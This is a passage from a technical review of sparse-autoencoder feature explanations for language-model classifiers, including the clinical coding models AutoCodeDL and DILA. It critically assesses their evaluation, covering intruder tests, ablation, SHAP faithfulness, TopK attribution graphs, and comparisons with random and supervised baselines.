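The 44% for random directions is the result to compare with, since it is far above guessing. Tokens that lie far along any one direction probably have similar embeddings, so they often have something in common. With samples of 100, each of the experts' scores has a standard error of about 5 points, so the advantage of L1 features over random directions could easily be chance, and the advantage of SPINE features is only suggestive. The language model's results cover thousands of features and show a smaller but more reliable advantage. The dictionaries also have eight times as many features as the baselines, so they contain many more recognizable ones in total (2,828 for L1, against 299 for random directions).

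Label attention did best on this test, and also on a measure of how similar the top tokens are in meaning. With the top two tokens for each code or feature, label attention scored 0.42, L1 features 0.31 and random directions 0.26. This is expected because label attention learns in training which tokens go with each code, while the autoencoder is trained without the codes. The comparison also uses the strongest tokens for a code across many notes, and that list can be coherent even if label attention highlights "and" in a particular note.

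The similarity measure can miss real themes. One SPINE feature responds to food, fluids and gastric emptying, among other things. These words aren't close in meaning, so the feature scored low. Wu and colleagues still consider it coherent and found that it predicts a code for acidosis.

### DILA, a classifier with a dictionary inside

AutoCodeDL explains a model that already exists. DILA replaces the model's label attention with a version that people can read. For a given code, the token at position i gets the score

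eᵢ = fᵢ₁m₁ + fᵢ₂m₂ + …,

where fᵢₖ is the activation of feature k at that position and mₖ is a learned weight that connects feature k to the code. Softmax turns the scores into attention weights as usual. If a wound feature has an activation of 2 at "and" and a weight of 1.5 for the wound code, "and" scores 3. It then gets about 20 times as much attention as a token with a score of 0.

The weights form a table with a row for each feature and a column for each code. The table shows which features get attention for diabetes codes, for instance, without reference to a particular note. Wu and colleagues set the starting values by running the official description of each code through the model and averaging the features of its words. They then trained the autoencoder and the classifier together.

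In DILA, the dictionary features determine only the attention weights. The model uses these weights to add up the original dense embeddings, and a final layer computes the probabilities from the result. Information that the dictionary misses can therefore still affect a prediction. A large weight shows that the model attends to tokens with that feature, but not whether the feature counts for or against a code.

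In the intruder test, two experts succeeded on 67% and 69% of DILA's features, but on only 43% and 42% of the dense units those features replaced. A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance, even with samples of 100. The experts scored 23% and 19% on the paper's random baseline, which consists of unrelated pieces of text and so only confirms the success rate of guessing. Random directions would have been a harder baseline, as they were for AutoCodeDL.

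OpenBioLLM also wrote short descriptions of the features for which it had found the intruder. The experts agreed with 83% and 92% of them, compared with 79% and 82% for the dense units. Most of the descriptions they rejected were too general, such as "knee amputation" for a feature about amputations above the knee. OpenBioLLM invented one description, interpreting the fragment "ig ris" as a reference to insulin injections.

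In another test, the experts saw a feature with its description and chose which of two sets of codes had the largest weights for it. They were right 73% and 69% of the time, compared with 65% and 60% for the dense units and 50% for guessing. The model seems to have caused many of their mistakes. For example, its top codes for a feature about gallstones and stents were for stitching torn organs.

### Why other codes did not change at all

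DILA's most impressive result comes from an ablation test in which Wu and colleagues set the weights of all active features to zero for the most probable code in each note. That code's probability fell by 0.954 on average, and no other code's probability changed. When they removed the embeddings of the highlighted tokens instead, the target code's probability fell by 0.953, but the probabilities of the other codes changed by a total of 21.7. They conclude that the weights give an extremely precise explanation.

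The zero effect on other codes follows from DILA's design. DILA gives each code its own column of weights and computes each code's attention separately, so changing one column cannot affect another code. This would be true even if the weights were random and the features meaningless. Ordinary label attention also has a separate learned vector for each code, and setting that vector to zero would leave the other codes unchanged too. The experiment instead compared an edit to one code's weights with an edit to embeddings that all codes share.

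The large fall for the target code is also hard to interpret. With all the relevant weights at zero, every token scores 0 and gets equal attention. In a note of 2,000 tokens, each token in the passage that mattered gets a weight of only 1/2,000. The fall shows that the prediction depends on attention to the right passage, but not which feature directed attention there or whether that feature's description is correct. Removing one feature at a time would have been more informative.

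### Accuracy and speed

Interpretable models are often less accurate, but the results are ambiguous about whether DILA is. The table compares DILA with PLM-ICD, the coding model it modifies. Micro F1 pools all code assignments, so common codes affect it most. Macro F1 averages the scores for individual codes, so rare codes count as much as common ones.

| Model | Micro F1 | Macro F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
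| DILA | 54.9 | 27.2 |
| PLM-ICD, retrained by Wu and colleagues | 54.6 | 26.5 |
| PLM-ICD, as published | 59.6 | 26.6 |

DILA matched the retrained PLM-ICD but scored almost 5 points below the published one on micro F1. Wu and colleagues attribute the gap to memory limits that forced them to use smaller training batches, which is plausible because both of their models were affected. But DILA's encoder had already been trained on medical coding, unlike the one used for the retrained PLM-ICD. This gave DILA an advantage in the comparison, so it is still unclear whether the dictionary reduces accuracy.

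DILA takes about a day to train and then produces explanations quickly. It computes the attention weights for a note in 0.04 seconds and finds the note's features in another 0.03, while Kernel SHAP took 62 minutes for a single note. But Kernel SHAP is one of the slowest token methods, and ordinary label attention also takes only about 0.04 seconds, so DILA's advantage is in what its explanations contain.

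### An attempt to repair one code

A readable table of weights should make mistakes easier to find and fix. Wu and colleagues found many odd connections in their table, including one between athlete's foot and ovarian cancer. The model often wrongly assigned code 99.20, for injecting drugs that stop blood platelets from clumping, and they tried to fix this.

Among the 100 features most relevant to this code, they found seven that had nothing to do with it. These included features about Down syndrome and similar disorders, jaundice in newborns, shoulder fractures and knee replacements. They set the seven weights to zero and counted the errors again:

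| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code assigned wrongly | 164 | 158 |
| Code missed | 66 | 68 |

The repair removed six errors and added two, a net improvement of 4 out of 230. The researchers did not try removing seven other features for comparison, so even this small gain could be luck. They suggest that the remaining errors require changes to other weights.

There are at least two other possible explanations. A feature about newborn jaundice is probably inactive in most notes about heart patients, so its weight would rarely matter, however wrong it looks. Many errors may also come from the dense embeddings and the final layer, which the table does not describe. Either way, the researchers easily found a connection that looked wrong, but it did not lead them to the cause of most errors.

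### Later work

Neither paper appears to have a published replication. Later research on explainable coding has mostly continued to look for evidence in the text. *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (2025) judges explanations by sufficiency, comprehensiveness and overlap with passages that people marked. *From Documents to Spans* (2026) uses language models to extract supporting passages and finds them for 78.2% of the code assignments in MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the database. Human evaluators judged 96.8% of 4,645 passages plausible, although these had already passed a language model's check. A coder can verify such a passage directly, which may explain why this approach has attracted more work.

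The closest successor to AutoCodeDL, *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (Mu and Chen, 2026), deals with a different task, predicting from discharge notes whether patients would die within 30 days of leaving the hospital. A language model labeled the dictionary features. Mu and Chen suppressed any feature the model classified three times as a trace of formatting or de-identification and as unrelated to mortality, then trained the rest of the classifier without those features.

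Mu and Chen also tried deleting such artifacts from the notes before training, which allows a useful comparison between features and text. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve for their TopK dictionaries. This measure suits rare outcomes, and higher values are better.

| Model and layer | Ordinary training | Artifacts deleted from text | Features suppressed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
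| ClinicalBERT, layer 8 | 0.209 | 0.185 | 0.236 |
| ClinicalBERT, layer 11 | 0.231 | 0.245 | 0.246 |
| Clinical-Longformer, layer 8 | 0.243 | 0.230 | 0.236 |
| Clinical-Longformer, layer 11 | 0.265 | 0.265 | 0.270 |

Suppressing features beat deleting text in all four cases, but by no more than 0.006 in three of them. This modestly supports working with features, but it concerns improving a model rather than explaining a prediction. No clinician checked the language model's labels, and all the notes came from one hospital.

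Individual features may not be stable across training runs. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) trained dictionaries on a model that processes sequences of medical events from health records instead of text. Only 21% of the features reappeared when training started from a different random seed, and the paper advises treating single features as illustrations. Neither AutoCodeDL nor DILA includes this check. If their dictionaries are equally unstable, a hospital that retrained one could get different reasons for the same code from the same model.

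Wu and colleagues' strongest result is that experts recognize themes in DILA's features far more often than in dense units. They have not shown that these themes explain the model's codes better than highlighted text does, or that they help anyone assign codes. The experts judged short lists of tokens and codes, without a patient's note to work on. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Can Current Explainability Help Provide References in Clinical Notes to Support Humans*, concluded that a system more accurate than human coders still needed professional coders, given the explanations available at the time. To test whether features change that, researchers could give coders the same notes and suggested codes, some of them wrong, along with either highlighted passages or features, and compare the coders' errors.

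## Tests that intervene on features

Researchers can test a feature explanation by changing features inside the model and measuring how the output responds. Such experiments can answer three different questions:

- Does the dictionary preserve the model's predictions? To find out, researchers replace the original embedding with the one that the dictionary rebuilds.
- Does a particular feature affect the predictions? Here they remove that feature and run the rest of the model.
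- Does an importance score predict the effect? They compare SHAP values or similar scores with the changes they measured.

A good answer to one question doesn't settle the others. A dictionary could rebuild every embedding perfectly and still contain features that have no effect on their own, and a feature with a large effect could have a low score.

### Measuring the effect of a feature

Recovery accuracy is the share of texts for which the model predicts the same label from the rebuilt embedding as from the original. The metric compares the model's two predictions with each other, not with the correct label, so a wrong prediction counts as recovered if it stays the same.

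For the second question, Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, define several measures. The label-flip rate is the share of texts whose predicted label changes when the researchers remove a feature. Total variation distance also registers changes that leave the label alone:

TVD = ½ × Σ |p_c − q_c|,

where p_c and q_c are the probabilities of label c before and after the removal, and the sum runs over all labels. It ranges from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for no overlap. The two measures can disagree, as in these invented cases with three labels:

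| Before | After | Label flips | TVD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.45, 0.40, 0.15 | No | 0.15 |
| 0.49, 0.48, 0.03 | 0.48, 0.49, 0.03 | Yes | 0.01 |

How important a feature appears depends just as much on which texts the results are averaged over. Suppose a wound feature is active in 10 of 1,000 notes, and removing it changes the label in 5 of those 10. A more general feature is active in all 1,000 notes, and removing it changes 20 labels. The wound feature looks less important if the flip rate is averaged over all notes (0.5% versus 2%), but more important if each feature's rate is averaged only over the notes where it is active (50% versus 2%).

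Averaging over all texts undervalues rare features, because removing a feature does nothing in texts where it is inactive, and those zeros lower the average. Le Bail and colleagues therefore average only over texts where the feature is active. This is better for explaining a single prediction, since the explanation would only name features that are active in that text. The average over all texts instead measures how much the model's overall behavior depends on the feature.

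### ClassifSAE

An ordinary dictionary has thousands of features, most of them irrelevant to any given classification task. Le Bail and colleagues' method, ClassifSAE, trains a small linear classifier together with the autoencoder. The classifier receives only a subset of the features and learns to reproduce the labels that the language model predicts. Training therefore moves information about the labels into this subset, and the explanation uses only these features. The other features only help to rebuild the embedding.

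ClassifSAE also limits how often each feature is active. TopK fixes the number of active features per text, but a single feature can still be active in most texts, which happened often on these fairly small datasets. ClassifSAE sets a target of 10% of texts, so in a training batch of 500, it penalizes a feature only for activations beyond 50 texts.

The researchers tested seven language models, from BERT with 110 million parameters to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The four datasets covered news topics, movie reviews, the sentiment of tweets and offensive tweets. Each method had to find 20 features, which it took from the single embedding that the model uses to predict the label. The four rivals were:

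- ICA
- an ordinary TopK autoencoder
- ConceptSHAP, which looks for directions that are sufficient to reproduce the model's predictions
- HI-Concept, which extends ConceptSHAP by also training for a large effect when concepts are removed

The table averages the published results over the seven models. The similarity column shows how closely texts that activate the same feature resemble each other, according to a separate sentence-embedding model. A score of zero means they are as similar as an average pair of texts from the dataset.

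| Method | Recovery accuracy | Label-flip rate when active | Similarity of activating texts | Share of texts where active |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HI-Concept | 99.2% | 21.0% | 0.12 | 51% |
| ClassifSAE | 96.9% | 13.4% | 0.41 | 9% |
| TopK autoencoder | 94.9% | 6.9% | 0.19 | 30% |
| ConceptSHAP | 94.8% | 3.4% | 0.28 | 32% |
| ICA | 98.2% | 3.1% | 0.02 | 100% |

ClassifSAE had the second-largest effect on labels and the most coherent features. Its effect on labels ranked third on Mistral 7B, just behind the ordinary autoencoder (11.3% against 11.6%), but first on Llama (17.6% against 7.3% for HI-Concept). All results come from a single random seed.

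Le Bail and colleagues conclude that current methods trade causal effect against interpretability. Part of this trade-off probably comes from how often the features are active. If news texts are split equally among four topics, a feature that is active in half of them has to cover at least two topics, so the texts that activate it can't be very similar. ClassifSAE's 10% activity target directly discourages such features. When the researchers tested its two additions separately on one model, the limit on activity raised similarity more, and the joint classifier raised the effect of removing a feature more.

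The ranking also depends on averaging only over texts where a feature is active. By a rough calculation, removing a ClassifSAE feature changes the label of about 1.2% of all texts (13.4% of the 9% where it is active). That is less than ICA's 3.1%, although few people would prefer ICA's features as explanations.

HI-Concept's lead in causal effect is unsurprising because its training objective is similar to what the test measures. ClassifSAE has a smaller advantage of the same kind because it learns from the model's predicted labels. Its features could therefore merely restate those labels, but the published examples are more specific. On news texts, for instance, one feature responded to technology companies and another to cybersecurity and spam.

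A high flip rate can also come from a poor reconstruction. The researchers compare predictions with and without the feature, but both predictions start from the reconstructed embedding. For Llama on tweet sentiment, the ordinary autoencoder had the highest flip rate of all five methods, about 29%. Its recovery accuracy was 70.5%, so reconstruction had already changed about three in ten predictions before any feature was removed.

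To check for features that duplicate each other, Le Bail and colleagues assigned each feature to the label for which it was most active and removed a growing share of each group. In a test on news texts, accuracy fell steadily as they removed ClassifSAE's features. With the ordinary autoencoder, accuracy fell less at first, and the drop became as large only when they had removed the whole group, which suggests that the remaining features had compensated for the removed ones.

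In one example, the model labeled a news item about Lithuania beating the United States at Olympic basketball "World" instead of "Sports". Three ClassifSAE features were active, two associated with sports and one with world events. The researchers used Integrated Gradients to trace each feature back to the words, and found that the world-events feature depended strongly on "(AFP) AFP", the name of a news agency. Combining features with token attribution gives a more useful explanation than either alone, and it is easy to check by deleting the agency's name and seeing whether the label changes.

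### When recovery accuracy is misleading

Recovery accuracy depends on what turns the features back into a prediction. An autoencoder uses a linear decoder followed by the rest of the model. ConceptSHAP and HI-Concept rebuild the embedding with a trained two-layer network, and that network may compensate for poor concepts.

In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja show that this can happen, although their experiments concern images and only the last layer of the classifier. They argue that the surrogate, their term for the component that maps concepts to a prediction, should be simple enough for a person to follow. Otherwise a reader could understand every concept and still not see how they lead to the prediction.

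Their test starts with a perfect explanation, made from the last layer's own weights, and replaces parts of it with random numbers. A sound measure of faithfulness should get worse at each step:

| Surrogate | Perfect explanation | Random importance scores | Random scores and concepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ConceptSHAP's trained network | 9% | 9% | 98% |
| Rebuilding the embedding (from a method called ICE) | 100% | 100% | 3% |
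| Kumar and Ahuja's weighted sum | 100% | 98% | 1% |

The figures are recovery accuracies, which measure how often the surrogate predicted the same label as the model. ConceptSHAP's surrogate, with a million trained parameters, did far better with random concepts than with perfect ones. Presumably it learned to predict the label from random mixtures of the embedding. ICE's surrogate doesn't use the importance scores, so its accuracy is the same even when they are wrong.

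Even the weighted sum kept 98% of the labels when the importance scores were random, but the average total variation distance between its probabilities and the model's was 0.86, close to the maximum of 1. A method can therefore match the model's labels while its probabilities are very wrong. In a comparison of seven methods on photographs of objects, ICE and a sparse autoencoder both matched about 99% of the labels, but ICE's distance was 0.63 and the autoencoder's was 0.20, the lowest of the seven.

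If the same holds for text, HI-Concept's recovery accuracy of 99% may be partly due to its trained network, and studies should also report total variation distance. Kumar and Ahuja also object to tests that set a concept to zero, for the same reason that others object to deleting words. Their surrogate avoids this problem, but it works only when the rest of the model is linear.

### A bound on what the dictionary loses

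A dictionary that works well on a sample of texts may not work as well on others. In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) derive an upper bound on the average loss, in bits per token, of a next-token prediction model on new text. The bound uses only measurements made through the dictionary.

The researchers first run the model on a separate set of texts and collect every feature that appears, which gives them a pool. They then measure three quantities on fresh texts and add a margin for sampling error. With probability at least 1 − δ,

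R(M) ≤ R(pool) + ε + Δη + sampling margin.

The table explains each term and gives its value for Llama 3 8B with a dictionary at layer 30, tested on 10,000 texts.

| Term | Meaning | Bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R(pool) | Loss when the model runs on embeddings rebuilt from features in the pool | 6.2 |
| ε | Average change in loss when the full dictionary rebuilds the embedding | 0.9 |
| Δη | Largest possible difference in loss (17.0) times the share of texts that need a feature outside the pool (0.3%) | 0.05 |
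| Sampling margin | Allowance for having tested a limited number of texts | 0.75 |
| Total | Upper limit on the original model's loss | 7.9 |

The proof has two main steps. First, the original model's loss can't exceed the loss with the full dictionary by more than ε, the average size of the difference. Second, restricting the dictionary to the pool doesn't change the loss for texts whose features are all in the pool, and changes it by at most Δ for other texts. This maximum exists because the researchers mix the model's predictions with an equal share of uniform guessing, so no token gets a probability near zero. The sampling margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N test texts.

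The coverage term matters when the pool comes from too little text. When the pool came from an eighth as much text, 25% of test texts needed a feature outside it, and the limit rose from 7.9 to 12.1 bits.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal call the guarantee informative if it is lower than the loss from guessing uniformly, which is 17.0 bits for Llama. This is a weak standard, since the model's own loss was only 5.3 bits and the rebuilt embedding at layer 30 led to the same most likely next token in just 67% of cases. A dictionary at layer 20 also met the standard given enough test texts, although agreement was only 36%. At layers 4 to 16, no number of test texts would have been enough. The layer mattered much less in GPT-2 Small, so this pattern may be specific to certain models or dictionaries.

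The guarantee covers only predictive fidelity. No term involves the feature descriptions, so swapping the descriptions "failure of wound healing" and "medication" would not change the result. No term measures the effect of a single feature. The loss is also an average over all tokens, so it can be low even if the dictionary drops information that matters for a rare label.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that they do not test whether features are meaningful or play a causal role. In one experiment, they assigned each activation to the wrong feature, and the loss changed much more than with the correct assignment. They note that a dictionary nobody could interpret might show the same effect.

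### Importance scores compared with measured effects

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, take up the third question. They used sentences from movie reviews and a dictionary of 32,768 features at layer 7 of GPT-2 Small. Since GPT-2 is not a sentiment classifier, they trained two small classifiers, called probes, to predict sentiment from the features at the last token. One was linear and the other was a small neural network. They then scored the features with SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input.

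To measure real effects, they increased one feature at a time and recorded the change in GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. The main comparison covered 116 features that were active in at least 5% of sentences and had a non-zero weight in the linear probe.

On the neural probe, the three methods agreed fairly well about which features were important, with rank correlations from 0.42 to 0.80. Their correlations with the measured effects were much weaker:

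| Score | Size of the effect | Direction of the effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SHAP, neural probe | 0.28* | −0.16 |
| Integrated Gradients, neural probe | 0.28* | −0.05 |
| Gradient times input, neural probe | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| All three methods, linear probe | 0.26* | −0.05 |
| Weights of the linear probe | 0.10 | 0.41* |

The asterisks mark correlations that remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Agreement between attribution methods is therefore poor evidence that any of them is right. But the results are weaker evidence against SHAP than they appear.

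One possible reason the SHAP scores don't match the intervention measurements is that SHAP explained the probe, while the interventions changed GPT-2. SHAP values for a linear probe are exact, so the mismatch there must come from differences between the probe and GPT-2 or from how the researchers summarized the scores.

The other reason is that summary. The table uses scores averaged over 2,000 sentences, and for a linear probe the average score of a feature is

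weight × (mean activation in the test sentences − mean activation in the reference sentences).

Both sets of sentences are random samples from the same dataset, so the difference in parentheses, including its sign, is mostly due to chance. The average score therefore can't show a feature's direction, even if the weight does. This would explain why the weights predicted direction but the SHAP scores built from them did not.

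Scores for individual sentences avoid this problem. Among features active in the sentence, these scores had a correlation with the direction of the effect of 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the neural one, compared with −0.31 and −0.44 for the averaged scores. These correlations are still too weak to rely on. Individual scores were no better than averaged ones at predicting the size of the effect once the researchers left out inactive features.

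Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences in known ways. In 100 cases they added a clause such as "it was wonderful" to a sentence without sentiment words, and in another 100 they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word. They then checked whether SHAP ranked the features whose activation had changed above randomly chosen ones. AUROC is the probability that a changed feature ranks above a randomly chosen one, so guessing gives 0.5. SHAP scored 0.792 for insertions and 0.520 for deletions.

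GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction in 77% of deletions and 70% of insertions, so the failure on deletions was not because the model ignored them. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion causes small changes in many features. The design may also have favored insertions, because the new clause came at the end of the sentence, where the researchers read the features, while a deleted word could be anywhere. Either way, the result resembles a limitation of token scores, which cannot highlight the evidence when it is a missing word.

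### Scores from the model's own gradients

Researchers often choose features by how closely their activations track a behavior, for example by comparing average activations between two groups of texts. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) shows that such scores do not in general determine the effect of changing a feature.

Suppose, for example, that two numbers in an embedding are always equal in natural text, but the model reads only the second. The first number predicts the output perfectly, yet changing it has no effect. Natural text cannot reveal this, because the two numbers never differ there. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that, unless something is known about the form of the model, activations and outputs alone cannot determine even the sign of an intervention's effect when the intervention moves the embedding in a direction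 in which the texts never vary.

The model's gradients supply the missing information, since multiplying them by the change in the embedding gives an estimate of the effect. Guo and colleagues also split the difference between this estimate and the prediction of a linear probe into three parts:

- The output may respond to the feature along a curve, so that the trend across texts differs from the model's sensitivity in each text.
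- Other things that affect the output may vary together with the feature, including information at other positions.
- The feature may be strongest in texts where the model is unusually sensitive or insensitive to it.

The tests covered four models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 8B, and eleven tasks, such as recalling capitals and simple arithmetic. Gradients correctly predicted whether removing a single feature would raise or lower the output in 91% to 97% of cases, and probes did so in 17% to 35%. The figures for probes are below 50% partly because a prediction of no change counted as wrong. The probes read only the last position, so they predicted no change for features active only earlier in the text. Probes that averaged over positions largely avoided this problem but still overestimated the effects.

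In one example, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the continuation of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that a discovery method had ranked first barely changed that probability, while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. The gradient predicted both results closely. The researchers picked this example after seeing their main results, so it is an illustration rather than a test.

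These findings help explain those of Xie and Al-Moubayed, whose gradients passed through a probe, while Guo and colleagues used gradients of the language model's own output. The studies differ in other ways too, but the choice of what to explain probably mattered more than the choice between SHAP and gradients.

Gradients predicted the effects of small changes to a feature almost exactly, and usually gave the right sign for changes as large as the feature's highest activation. At five times that size, the prediction was off by more than half in most cases. Sets of features chosen by gradient had larger effects than sets chosen by correlation in every task and model, but they beat a more elaborate discovery method on only three of the four models.

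### Attribution graphs and the TopK cutoff

An attribution graph extends feature scores across layers by estimating how each feature at one layer affects the features at the next. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) found that these estimates often fail for TopK dictionaries because small changes can alter which features are selected.

Suppose a dictionary keeps the two strongest of three features, with encoder scores of 1.00, 0.52 and 0.50. The activations are then 1.00, 0.52 and 0. If removing a feature at the previous layer lowers the second score by 0.03, the third feature replaces the second, and the activations become 1.00, 0 and 0.50. A standard graph still selects the first two features, so it predicts 1.00, 0.49 and 0.

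In five pairs of public dictionaries for small Pythia models, removing one feature changed which features were selected at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. Li's alternative, the margin graph, adds the predicted changes to all the scores and then selects the top features again. On one pair, this reduced the median error from 0.739 to 0.121, where 1 is the error from predicting no change. For a ReLU dictionary, which has no fixed number of active features, the standard graph's error was only 0.075.

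The margin graph, though more accurate, predicted the model's behavior less well than the standard graph. Li put each graph's predicted activations into the model and tested whether the model would choose a verb that agreed with its subject. The margin graph's average error was 0.285, compared with 0.146 for the standard graph and 0.237 for predicting no change.

The reconstruction error explains this. When one feature replaces another, the rebuilt embedding changes sharply, but the model's actual embedding changes much less, and a change in the reconstruction error makes up the difference. Li's test kept the old reconstruction error, so nothing offset the sharp change. A feature can therefore appear in or vanish from an explanation even when the model's actual embedding changes little.

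The cutoff also makes graphs less stable across training runs. Li trained dictionaries from different random seeds and rewrote one dictionary's graph in terms of another's features. This reproduced 85% of the original graph (measured by squared strength) when all the features were available, but only 47% when limited to the second dictionary's selected features. Most of the loss involved features just below the cutoff. A graph based on selected features therefore depends partly on the training run, at least in models this small.

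### Why features still need attribution

Feature scores, like token scores, depend on choices that are usually left out of the explanation, such as whether researchers set a feature to zero or to its average, and at which positions. In Xie and Al-Moubayed's experiment, the correlation between SHAP scores for the neural probe and the size of the effect was 0.28 when they changed features only at the last token. When they changed features at every token, it fell to 0.21 and was no longer significant. Duplicate features can also hide each other's effects, just as repeated words can.

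One practical advantage of features is that a classifier reading a single embedding may have only ten or twenty active ones, few enough to remove one at a time. Rerunning the next layer for 48 such changes took Li about 3 milliseconds, less time than building the margin graph. For a long clinical note, researchers would first have to use gradients to narrow the list. They can then remove the few features named in an explanation and report the measured effect next to each description.

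## Comparisons with random, neuron and supervised baselines

A feature with a sensible description looks like evidence that training the dictionary was worthwhile. But people can find a theme in almost any list of similar passages. In the test of AutoCodeDL, experts spotted the intruder for 44% of random directions, more than twice the rate of guessing. A readable feature therefore proves little until researchers have run the same test on an alternative that lacks something the dictionary has. Each alternative isolates a different possible reason for a good score:

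| Alternative | What is missing | What an equal score would mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dictionary with random parts | Some of the dictionary's training | The test does not require that training |
| Dictionary for a model with random weights | Everything the model learned | The features may reflect the text, not the model |
| The model's own neurons | The dictionary | Researchers could do without one |
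| Classifier trained on labeled embeddings | Readable features | Features do not improve accuracy, so their value must lie in being readable |

### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, handicapped either the encoder, which sets the activations, or the decoder, which supplies the directions, in three ways:

- Fixed directions: every direction is random and never changes, while the encoder learns as usual.
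- Nearly fixed directions: every direction starts at random and must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular).
- Fixed encoder: the encoder's weights are random, so chance largely determines which texts activate a feature. Only the activation thresholds and the directions learn.

They trained these and ordinary dictionaries on 500 million tokens. The table shows results for the middle of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, averaged over three training runs. The dictionaries had 73,728 features, about 160 of them active per token.

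| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Editing facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Nearly fixed directions | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Fixed directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Fixed encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Explained variance is the share of the embeddings' variation that the dictionary reproduces. The other tests follow SAEBench, a benchmark by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025). Sparse probing picks the features whose average activation differs most between texts with and without some property, such as positive sentiment, and trains a classifier on those features alone. Guessing would score 0.5. The editing test replaces some of the activations at "Paris" with those from "Tokyo". Its score averages how well the edit changes the intended fact (the country) and how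 well it preserves others (such as the language).

The researchers also had a language model describe 200 features per dictionary and predict from each description which passages would activate the feature. The predictions were 90% accurate for the fully trained dictionary and 88% accurate for the one with nearly fixed directions.

Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that the partly random dictionaries match fully trained ones. On each test, they compare the fully trained dictionary with whichever of the three partly random ones did best, but none of the three did well on every test. Across all the models and layers they tried, fully trained dictionaries did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-feature probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

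The nearly fixed directions are also less random than they sound. If r is the random starting point and t is any direction perpendicular to it, the rule allows the direction

0.8r + 0.6t,

which has a similarity of 0.6 with t. Training can therefore adapt every direction quite a lot. But a stricter limit of 0.95, which reduces 0.6 to 0.31, lowered the probing score only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. These two tests evidently do not require well-placed directions.

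The editing test was even less informative at a later layer of Gemma and in Llama 3 8B, where fully trained dictionaries scored only 0.51 to 0.53. An edit that did nothing would score 0.5, because it would preserve every other fact but never change the intended one.

For feature descriptions, the fixed encoder is the most relevant control, because a description summarizes the texts that activate a feature. Only about 30% of the fixed encoder's features had descriptions with an accuracy above 70%, so training the encoder does make features more readable. The directions seem to matter much less for readability, although they determine how a prediction changes when researchers remove a feature. A good description is therefore no evidence that the feature has the right direction.

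Korznikov and colleagues also tested four dictionary designs on artificial embeddings whose true features they knew. Each embedding had 100 numbers and combined about 20 of 3,200 features. When all features were equally common, a TopK dictionary recovered 99.9% of them, while the other three designs recovered almost none, though they explained 67% of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common. All four explained 71% of the variance.

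This is a concern for medical coding, where the important feature may be a rare diagnosis. Unlike real features, the artificial ones occurred independently of each other, but a test with correlated features produced the same ranking. But TopK's advantage did not carry over to Gemma, where partly random TopK dictionaries were again competitive. The researchers present their work as a criticism of current tests, not a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

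### Dictionaries for models that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia language models with random numbers and trained ordinary TopK dictionaries on the resulting models. A language model then described 100 features from each dictionary and used each description to judge whether highlighted tokens in other passages activated the feature.

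In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, features from the trained and random versions got similar scores. Scores fell to about the level of guessing only when each token got a new random embedding every time it occurred. Readable features seem to require little more than a network that responds similarly to the same word each time, which even a random network does.

However, features in the random models responded to only one or a few tokens at every layer, while features in the later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range. A feature that responds only to the word "dehiscence" could therefore come from a random model, but one that also responds to "wound breakdown" and "failed to heal" probably could not. The single-word feature also adds little to what highlighting the word would show.

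Earlier studies found clearer differences between trained and random models. In the 2023 work on a single-layer model, readability scores separated the two, and a study of chess-playing models found that dictionaries extracted much more from trained ones. Heap and colleagues also found a larger gap in their smallest models. They suggest that language differs from chess because words already correspond to concepts that each occur rarely, so a dictionary can find readable features even in a random model.

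This control weakens descriptions as evidence that a model has learned a concept. It is less of a problem for ablation, which directly measures whether a feature affects a trained model's prediction.

### Classifiers trained with labels

When the only goal is to detect a property of a text, the obvious alternative to a dictionary is a classifier trained on the raw embeddings of labeled examples. In the 2024 note *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues compared the two on prompts about biological weapons. They asked readers to treat the results as preliminary, and the models they used, including Claude 3 Sonnet, are now old.

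On synthetic prompts, linear classifiers that used features did about as well as those that used raw embeddings, or slightly better. On a separate set labeled "human", raw embeddings were slightly better. Features had a clearer advantage on prompts translated into other languages or encodings, with an AUROC of 0.96 against 0.90. The researchers still recommend raw embeddings where accuracy matters most, because features add a lot of complexity.

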